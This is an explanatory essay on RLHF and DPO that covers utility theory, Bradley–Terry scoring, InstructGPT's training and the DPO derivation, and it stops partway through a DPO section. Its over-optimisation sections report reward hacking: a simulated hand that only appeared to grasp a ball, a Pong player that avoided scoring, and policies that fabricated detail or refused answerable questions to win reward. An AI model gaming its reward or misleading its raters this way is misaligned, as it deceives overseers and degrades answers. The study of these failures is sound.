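# RLHF and DPO: Training AI on Preference Orderings, and What the Orderings Carry

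## Preferences, utility and what a comparison records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a language model on judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one". A person, usually a paid annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons and adjust the model until it tends to produce the kind of response that wins. RLHF first fits a separate network that scores each response, then trains the language model towards high scores. DPO doesn't use a separate scoring network. Both methods assume that each response has a single hidden number and that the response with the higher number tends to win, an assumption much older than language models.

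In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge body of writing to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it continues a prompt in whatever way that writing makes likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, gives the right name but then runs on to topics such as the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and other further training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Part of the difference comes from instruction fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers token by token. Preference training is added to this, and it uses whole responses to show the model what to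 avoid as well as what to produce.

For some prompts, a program can replace the annotator by checking a sum against a known answer or running code against a set of tests. Developers now train on such automatic checks (verifiable rewards) in a separate stage. Comparisons are meant for the other prompts. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asked two models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the results side by side. No answer key can settle which poem is better, as it could settle who the president is. Asking annotators to write the ideal poem themselves would not help much either, because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it, as Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. In practice, though, annotators also compare answers to factual questions, and then a single choice has to reflect both whether the answer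 is true and whether it reads well.

### Orderings and utility functions

Economists have a precise idea of what it takes for a set of judgments to hang together. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce it through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person ticks "I prefer x to y", "I prefer y to x" or "I regard them as equally desirable". There is no box for "I like x much better". The answers form a preference ordering if they meet two conditions:

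- Completeness: for any two options, the person finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and it holds no trace of the reasons behind it.

Real people violate both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If that person has to tick a box, the form will record a preference they don't have. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire of 36 questions that compared nine holiday packages in pairs. Of roughly 1,300 respondents, only 15% never violated transitivity, and the median respondent gave inconsistent answers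 on six of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on one set that contained the same Paris weekend twice, with the price, hotel and food listed in a different order, and a slightly cheaper weekend with better food. Almost everyone called the two identical packages equal, yet many ranked them differently against the third because the details were listed in a different order.

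When the conditions do hold, a utility function can represent preferences over any finite set of options. It assigns each option a number so that x gets at least as high a number as y exactly when x is at least as good as y. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that such a function exists by constructing one. They assign 1 to the worst option (or options, if several tie), remove it, assign 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until no options are left. An infinite set may have no utility function. For example, if points in a square are ranked by their first coordinate, with the second used only to break ties, no assignment of real numbers reproduces the ranking. This problem doesn't arise for a language model's responses to a prompt, because a fixed vocabulary and a length limit make the number of possible responses finite.

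A utility function that represents a preference ranking is ordinal, so only the order of its values has meaning. Suppose a person ranks response a above b and c, which tie, and puts d last. The utilities 5, −1, −1 and −17 represent that ranking, and so do 3, 2, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same order. The gap of 16 between c and d in the first set therefore doesn't measure how much worse d is. The values also don't show whether one criterion has strict priority over another. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who wants above all to sit far back and only then, within a row, far to the left. With 40 rows of 50 seats, the formula 50 × row − column + 1 represents her preferences exactly. But someone who saw only the resulting scores, from 1 to 2,000, could not tell that she refuses on principle to trade rows for columns.

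Measuring strength of preference requires more than a ranking. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured it with gambles. If a person prefers response A to B and B to C, we can ask what chance of A would make them indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that yields either A or C. If the answer is 80%, B has utility 0.8 on a scale where A has 1 and C has 0. Another person with the same ranking might answer 10%. Their theorem requires preferences over lotteries to be complete, transitive and continuous (some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B) and to satisfy independence (improving one prize improves the lottery, whatever the other prizes are). If these conditions hold, we can assign utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These utilities are called cardinal, and they are fixed except for the choice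 of zero and unit, like temperatures.

Independence describes people's choices about as well as transitivity does. Osborne and Rubinstein asked 7,932 students two questions. The first was a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second was a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The first pair is the second with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so independence requires anyone who chooses the $4,000 gamble in one question to choose it in the other. About 44% chose the $4,000 gamble in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second, and only about half answered consistently.

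Lambert says RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify fitting a single score, but objects that almost none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. Annotators' preferences drift while they work, depend on framing, and combine several dimensions into one. A language model is itself a lottery, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In that role the literature calls it a policy. Training that raises a policy's average score treats the scores as cardinal utilities. But annotators compare texts, never gambles over texts, so any information about the strength of their preferences has to come from how often people choose one text over another.

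### Scores from choice frequencies

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the observation that a judge who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on several occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of its excellence, and that these impressions vary around a typical level. The better specimen loses whenever its impression falls below the other's. This happens more often the closer the two specimens are on the scale, so the proportion of wins measures the distance between them. In the simplest version, where the impressions of the two specimens vary independently and by the same amount, a specimen that wins 75% of the time sits about 0.95 standard deviations above its rival.

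Thurstone specified that the judge must know which attribute to compare, such as weight, greyness or excellence, and may not answer "equal". The zero of the scale is arbitrary. When the judgments come from a group whose members each judge a pair once, the method also assumes that the members do not divide into groups with different biases about some feature of the specimens. The requirement of a known attribute and the assumption about bias are both harder to satisfy with pooled comparisons of chatbot answers, because "better" is a very loose attribute and annotators differ in what they look for. *Three Psychophysical Laws* adds that comparative judgments have no objective standard of correctness, and that the proportions used to build the scale are proportions of similar judgments, not of correct ones.

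In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a formula that is easier to handle, and it caught on. Reviewing the field later, Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, listed food technology, marketing research and sports competition among its main uses. It is also the formula behind RLHF and DPO. Give each response a score r. Then the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

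The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds, so it can also be calculated from observed frequencies. If 90% of annotators prefer A, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, about 2.2. At 99% it is ln 99, about 4.6. If everyone prefers A, the odds and the gap are both infinite, because no finite gap yields a probability of exactly 100%. This happens whenever a pair is judged only once, since a single judgment is always unanimous. In practice, scores stay finite only because something else constrains them, such as a single function having to fit many other pairs too.

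The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as 1,005 and 1,004. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no predictions. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether both responses to a prompt were good or both were dreadful, or whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. Doubling every score, however, turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scored response from 73% to 88%, so choice frequencies determine the unit of the scale, which a ranking alone cannot do.

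The unit measures how consistently annotators agree, however, and treating it as a measure of importance or strength of feeling requires a further assumption. Nearly every annotator will prefer a response without a typo to the same response with one, so the calculated gap between them will be wide. Two answers to a legal question may differ in a way that could cause the reader to lose a house, but if the difference is hard to spot and annotators split 55 to 45, the gap will be only 0.2.

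The formula also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two gaps of 1 add up to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. But the formula cannot represent cycles. Suppose each pair is compared equally often, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each result implies a gap of 0.85, but the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the scores alone cannot distinguish this consistent pattern of choices from indifference.

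This additivity rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle that the psychologist Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Under this principle, the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe it as the rule that characterises Luce's model of choice. With more than two options, the chance of choosing A becomes e^r(A) divided by the sum of e^r over all the options. In a familiar kind of counterexample, annotators divide evenly between a formal reply and a chatty one, and then a second chatty reply, almost identical to the first, is added. Under the principle, each reply would be chosen a third of the time, so the formal reply's share would fall from a half to a third. One would expect the people who like formality to keep choosing the formal reply, and the two chatty replies to share the other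 half.

Adding an option to a menu can also change what a choice means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange as well, and a visitor who would happily stay for tea but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. A comparison of two responses always has a menu of two, so the effect is less visible there, but the formula still assumes that each response has one score for a given prompt, whichever rival it faces. It cannot represent a middling answer that looks brilliant beside a terrible one and padded beside a crisp one.

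*The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) derives the logistic form from four conditions: Luce's principle, indifference to adding a constant to all utilities, indifference to how the options are presented, and indifference to changes in the utility of third options. On Breitmoser's reading of the evidence, the last two seem to fail in typical experiments. The Paris weekends are a small example of the third condition failing. The formula is still a smooth, convenient summary of which options tend to beat which, and it can be good enough for many purposes even if its axioms are false. But the failures affect what one can conclude from a high score.

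### Values and other signals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this approach, which came to be known as revealed preference, a person finds X at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y. Under that definition, an annotator who clicks on A prefers A, whatever her reasons. Critics reply that a preference is a state of mind, while a choice is an action that also depends on beliefs. If an annotator picks a medical answer with the wrong dose because she thinks the dose is right, the simple definition implies that she preferred the wrong answer, while critics would say that she preferred a correct answer and made a mistake. Whichever account is right, a preference dataset records her choice but not the belief behind it.

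*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the ambition to put human wants on one scale from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham to today's scoring networks. It lists the idea that any preference or goal can be quantified and measured among the assumptions RLHF has inherited. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrower objection that preference orderings bundle values together with other signals. It names RLHF and DPO among the techniques that inherit this problem, and proposes representing values separately. In its example, a person may put career before relationships out of their own ambition or because of pressure from others, and the choice looks the same from outside.

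From here on, a value is something a person would, on reflection, stand by as worth caring about, such as honesty. This is unrelated to the technical sense in reinforcement learning, where a value is an estimate of future reward. Other signals are anything else that affects a comparison, such as the length of a response, flattery, fatigue, error, social pressure or the wording of the instructions. The line is not always sharp, since a liking for short answers may be a passing taste in one annotator and a considered respect for the reader's time in another. But some cases are clear enough for the distinction to be useful. For example, hardly anyone would, on reflection, stand by having preferred an answer because they were tired.

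Suppose a user submits a short story and asks for an opinion. Response A praises the opening warmly but points out that the ending does not work. Response B says in a neutral tone that the story is fine. Two annotators both choose A, one for its honesty about the ending and the other for its kindness about the opening. Each comparison goes into the dataset as the prompt, the two responses and a mark beside A.

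Scores that fit the same comparisons equally well can train quite different models. Suppose a response's score is its honesty times one weight plus its flattery times another, and response A exceeds response B by one unit on each. If A wins 88% of such comparisons, their scores differ by 2, so the data establish only that the two weights sum to 2. Weights of 2 for honesty and 0 for flattery fit perfectly, as do 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. But these weights make different predictions for a new pair in which response C is one unit more honest and response D is one unit more flattering. The first set predicts that C wins 88% of the time, the second 12%, and the third 50%.

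More data can help, up to a point. If developers collect enough pairs like C and D, in which honesty and flattery favor different responses, they can identify the two weights separately. Suppose both weights are 1. The developers would then know that flattery influences their annotators as much as honesty does, but the fitted score would still reward both equally, because the formula does not distinguish a quality the annotators would stand by from one they would disown. Someone has to supply that judgment from outside the comparisons. Without it, when two people choose the same response, one because it is honest and the other because it flatters, the records of their choices are identical and don't determine whether a model trained on them learns to be honest or to flatter.

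## InstructGPT: from rankings to a reward and a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. They wanted to teach behaviors that a person can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as backflips by a one-legged robot. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average.

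A neural network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those rewards. Christiano and colleagues put the difference between two clips' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and fitted the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the robot's controller to maximize the predicted reward. The contractors compared new clips as the robot improved, so the network kept receiving comparisons of the robot's current behavior.

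People make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice therefore stays between 5% and 95%. Suppose two clips differ by 10 points and someone clicks on the wrong one. The assumption raises the predicted probability of that click from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 20, so fitting the click distorts the network's other scores less. But this only covers errors that are equally likely in either direction. A consistent bias, such as a liking for fast movement, still ends up in the reward.

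Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good, which went into the data as half a win for each. If they marked the clips as impossible to compare, the pair was left out. The method could therefore record indifference but not an inability to compare, and it made the ordering complete, in the previous section's sense, by excluding the pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

On eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward (the score programmed into the task). On one task, human comparisons worked better than artificial ones computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the wording of their instructions, which asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright and so happened to produce a more useful ordering.

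They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on and on. The reward network had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and the player maximised that part.

### Collecting the rankings

OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to general requests in ordinary language. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, and hired about 40 contractors as annotators. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and the annotators wrote the rest. Over 96% of the prompts were in English.

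The annotators first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model was the starting point for the rest of the training. It was also the reference policy, a fixed model that later versions should stay close to.

Annotators next provided the preference data by ranking between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Annotators also graded each response from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as giving harmful advice or failing to follow the instruction, but Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward only to the order. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but they dropped tied pairs before training, whereas the 2017 method had kept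 judgements that two responses were equally good.

OpenAI chose annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers when ranking responses and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75%. It also graded candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked them for which cultural groups they felt able to judge what was sensitive. Once hired, annotators received written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

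Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed this and put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what they "really care about". The training and evaluation comparisons therefore used different meanings of "better".

Annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, a rate that could arise in very different ways. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, two picked at random would agree about 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if annotators were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Most pairs went to only one annotator to limit costs, so the training data can't show which pairs were contentious.

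### Fitting the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model, the network that scores responses, from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by replacing the final layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a number. They then trained it to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs from a ranking:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Here x is the prompt, y_w the winning response, y_l the losing one, and r the score. If the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the loser is 2 points ahead it is 2.13. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. That probability is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the last, so pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin have little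 effect on it.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the pairs overlap. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing each prompt's pairs together prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each response only once. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so they set it at the average score of the annotators' own demonstrations.

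To test how well a reward model generalises across people, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. That is close to the rate at which annotators agree with one another, so a reward model predicted an annotator's choice nearly as well as another annotator would have.

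### Training the policy

The last step needed no new human judgments. On a further 31,000 prompts, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

E stands for an average. In the first part, x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the score for that response. The term with β is the KL penalty. It compares the probability of the response under the policy with its probability under the reference policy π_ref, and penalizes responses that training has made more likely. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.

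InstructGPT used β = 0.02, which is a small penalty. Making a response a thousand times more likely than before lowers its reward by 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.14 means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response about 53% of the time. The objective can therefore favor a large change in the model's behavior for a small predicted gain in annotator preference.

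The final term, weighted by γ, rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to passages z from the original pretraining text. Without it, the trained model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β instead never fully reversed these declines. Adding the pretraining term reversed much of them, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tests.

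Ouyang and colleagues maximised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network estimates how much reward to expect at each point in a response. If the response turns out better than expected, PPO raises the probability of the tokens that led there, and if it turns out worse, PPO lowers it. The samples come from the policy as it was before the update, so they become a poor guide once the policy has changed much. PPO therefore stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved beyond a narrow band, say 20% either way. This limit applies to each update, whereas the KL penalty applies to the total distance from the reference policy. (The objective without the pretraining term also has an exact solution on paper, which is where DPO starts.)

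The policy learns from its own responses, which change as it learns, unlike the fixed training texts in supervised fine-tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift in responses as one of the method's central concerns, because the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike any that annotators have compared.

Results reported in early 2022 showed that annotators preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. Training the largest version took about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3.

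Some of the improvement was in what most people would count as values. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Annotators may have tended to reward answers that merely sounded humble, and the reward model would then have learned to do the same.

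### What an annotator's judgment stands for

If the designers of a system look at a comparison and think the annotator chose wrongly, may they change it? Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the role the annotator has, and that developers rarely say which role they have in mind. Coyne distinguishes three:

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. The designers can overrule them freely.
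- Evidence: annotators supply information about some fact, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive. The designers may still disagree, but they have to take the information into account.
- Authority: annotators decide, because they represent the people whom the system will affect. Their choice counts even if the designers think it mistaken.

Each role calls for a different pipeline. Testing annotators against the designers' answers makes sense for the extension role but defeats the purpose of the authority role, which needs a random or representative group. High agreement among annotators is a good sign if there is a single right answer, but if they are meant to represent a divided public, it may mean that the group is unrepresentative.

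Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and Ouyang and colleagues say almost the same when they write that they are aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The hiring tests also fit, except for the question about which groups' sensitivities a candidate could judge, which treats annotators as a source of evidence. InstructGPT can't be classified as authority, because the annotators don't represent the people who will use the model, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

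Coyne also objects that the instructions told annotators to check whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying by whose standard. One annotator might apply company policy, another their own conscience, and a third their community's views, and the reward model would average the results.

Extending the designers' judgment assumes that they share one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes OpenAI's earlier system for summarising Reddit posts, defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". Yet the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, while annotators agreed with researchers on 77%. When the researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the initial disagreement seems to have come from things they had overlooked rather than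 from lasting differences in what they valued, although people may also go along with others when they discuss a question.

What counts as noise also depends on the annotator's role. Suppose an annotator marks down a breezy answer about a funeral because she finds the tone disrespectful, and the designers don't mind it. Her choice is an error if she serves as an extension of the designers, but it is what they asked for if she serves as an authority. Separating values from other signals therefore requires deciding whose values the ordering should carry, and the loss function works the same way in either case.

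### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues included a KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained policies with different values of β against an early version of their reward model, and asked annotators to compare the summaries with ones that Reddit users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted continued improvement, an effect called over-optimisation. With the most optimisation, the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the annotators' preferences.

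A small example shows how a score that is informative at first can turn harmful. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% something spurious. Let the spurious part be 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward ranks the two common answers correctly and puts the rare bad one on top. The best policy for a given β multiplies each original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, which gives the following results:

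| KL penalty | Share of the rare bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the gain in reward comes from choosing the good common answer over the mediocre one. Once that gain is used up, the model can raise the reward further only by giving the bad answer more often.

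Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this "gold" model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold model's scores served as their measure of response quality at every stage. They also tried best-of-n, a simpler form of optimisation that leaves the policy unchanged, samples n responses from it and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

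Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for two constants fitted to the data. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent the decline.

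Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models learned almost nothing. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred.

Their finding about the KL penalty is less favorable to the InstructGPT recipe. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

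Random error alone can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Picking responses with high scores then partly selects for high noise, so on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality would still keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after that stops helping.

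Whether the fall appears depends on how the reward model errs and how strongly one optimizes against it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n selection with this model does no harm.

In an experiment with small open models, Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) found that the gold score stopped improving but hardly fell. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. They credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that the penalty works like early stopping.

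More comparisons raise the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. A policy with a divergence of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K random responses, but comparisons can only guide the choice among responses they cover. The limit therefore depends on the smaller of M and e^K, and the best of n random draws improves only with √(log n). If M is the smaller, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by about 41%.

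With a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of annotators and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed √(log M). For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

Nor does a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons show what a policy will learn from it. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), several teams have found that more accurate reward models don't necessarily produce better language models. Wang and colleagues' experiment gives a vivid case. They built one reward model on Qwen and one on Llama, two families of pretrained models. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons, and both predicted 79.8% of held-out choices correctly. Policies trained against them then answered ordinary factual questions, as well as questions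 about studies, towns and companies that don't exist:

| Policy | Reward model | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (before training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, whether or not it was true. Policies trained with the Llama reward model learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. The prompts behind the comparisons rarely had false premises or lacked an answer, so the data didn't settle how to score responses to such questions, and the two reward models scored them differently. Wang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on fewer pairs (3,000 against 20,000) to equalise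 the models' accuracies, so the amount of data may have contributed to the difference.

The experiments with a gold model all treat its labels as the truth and measure how far a policy departs from its judgments. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since real labels can also differ from what people want. They cite a simulated robot hand from the 2017 project that was meant to grasp a ball. It learned to position itself so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball, and the people comparing clips chose those clips.

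## Direct preference optimisation: fitting the ordering without a reward model

InstructGPT's last training stage needs four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of it as the reference, the reward model, and a network that estimates expected reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept only the policy and the reference. Their method, DPO, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using almost the same loss that InstructGPT used for its reward model. Under certain conditions, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy, so whatever shaped the ordering shapes the model with either method. When those conditions don't hold, DPO can also go wrong in ways unrelated to what the annotators wanted.

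### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the objective in the previous section, without its pretraining term. For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where E averages over the responses y that π itself writes. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through the algebra one line at a time. Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, and r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), so the same policy minimises

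E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)))].

This would be the KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z(x). Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper probability distribution, and changes the quantity to be minimised only by log Z(x), which doesn't depend on π. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore

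π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The earlier table of three answers follows this rule, and Z(x) is easy to work out there. For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum.

RLHF avoids the sum by searching for the best policy with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

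r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The term that nobody can compute depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* and making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss, averaged over all comparisons:

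loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

As before, y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. The DPO loss is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with r replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the implicit reward. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely.

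Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form after shifting all the scores for a given prompt by the same amount. The shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so the substitution loses no generality. However, the proof assumes that π can be any probability distribution.

The loss takes about four lines of code. During training, developers use the policy only to compute the probabilities of the two texts in each comparison, not to generate new text. Since the reference model never changes, they can compute its probabilities once and store them, which according to Lambert cuts peak memory by about half.

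### From a 60:40 split to near certainty

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and 60% of annotators prefer one of them. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds between the responses by e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The preferred response ends up with about 98% of their combined probability.

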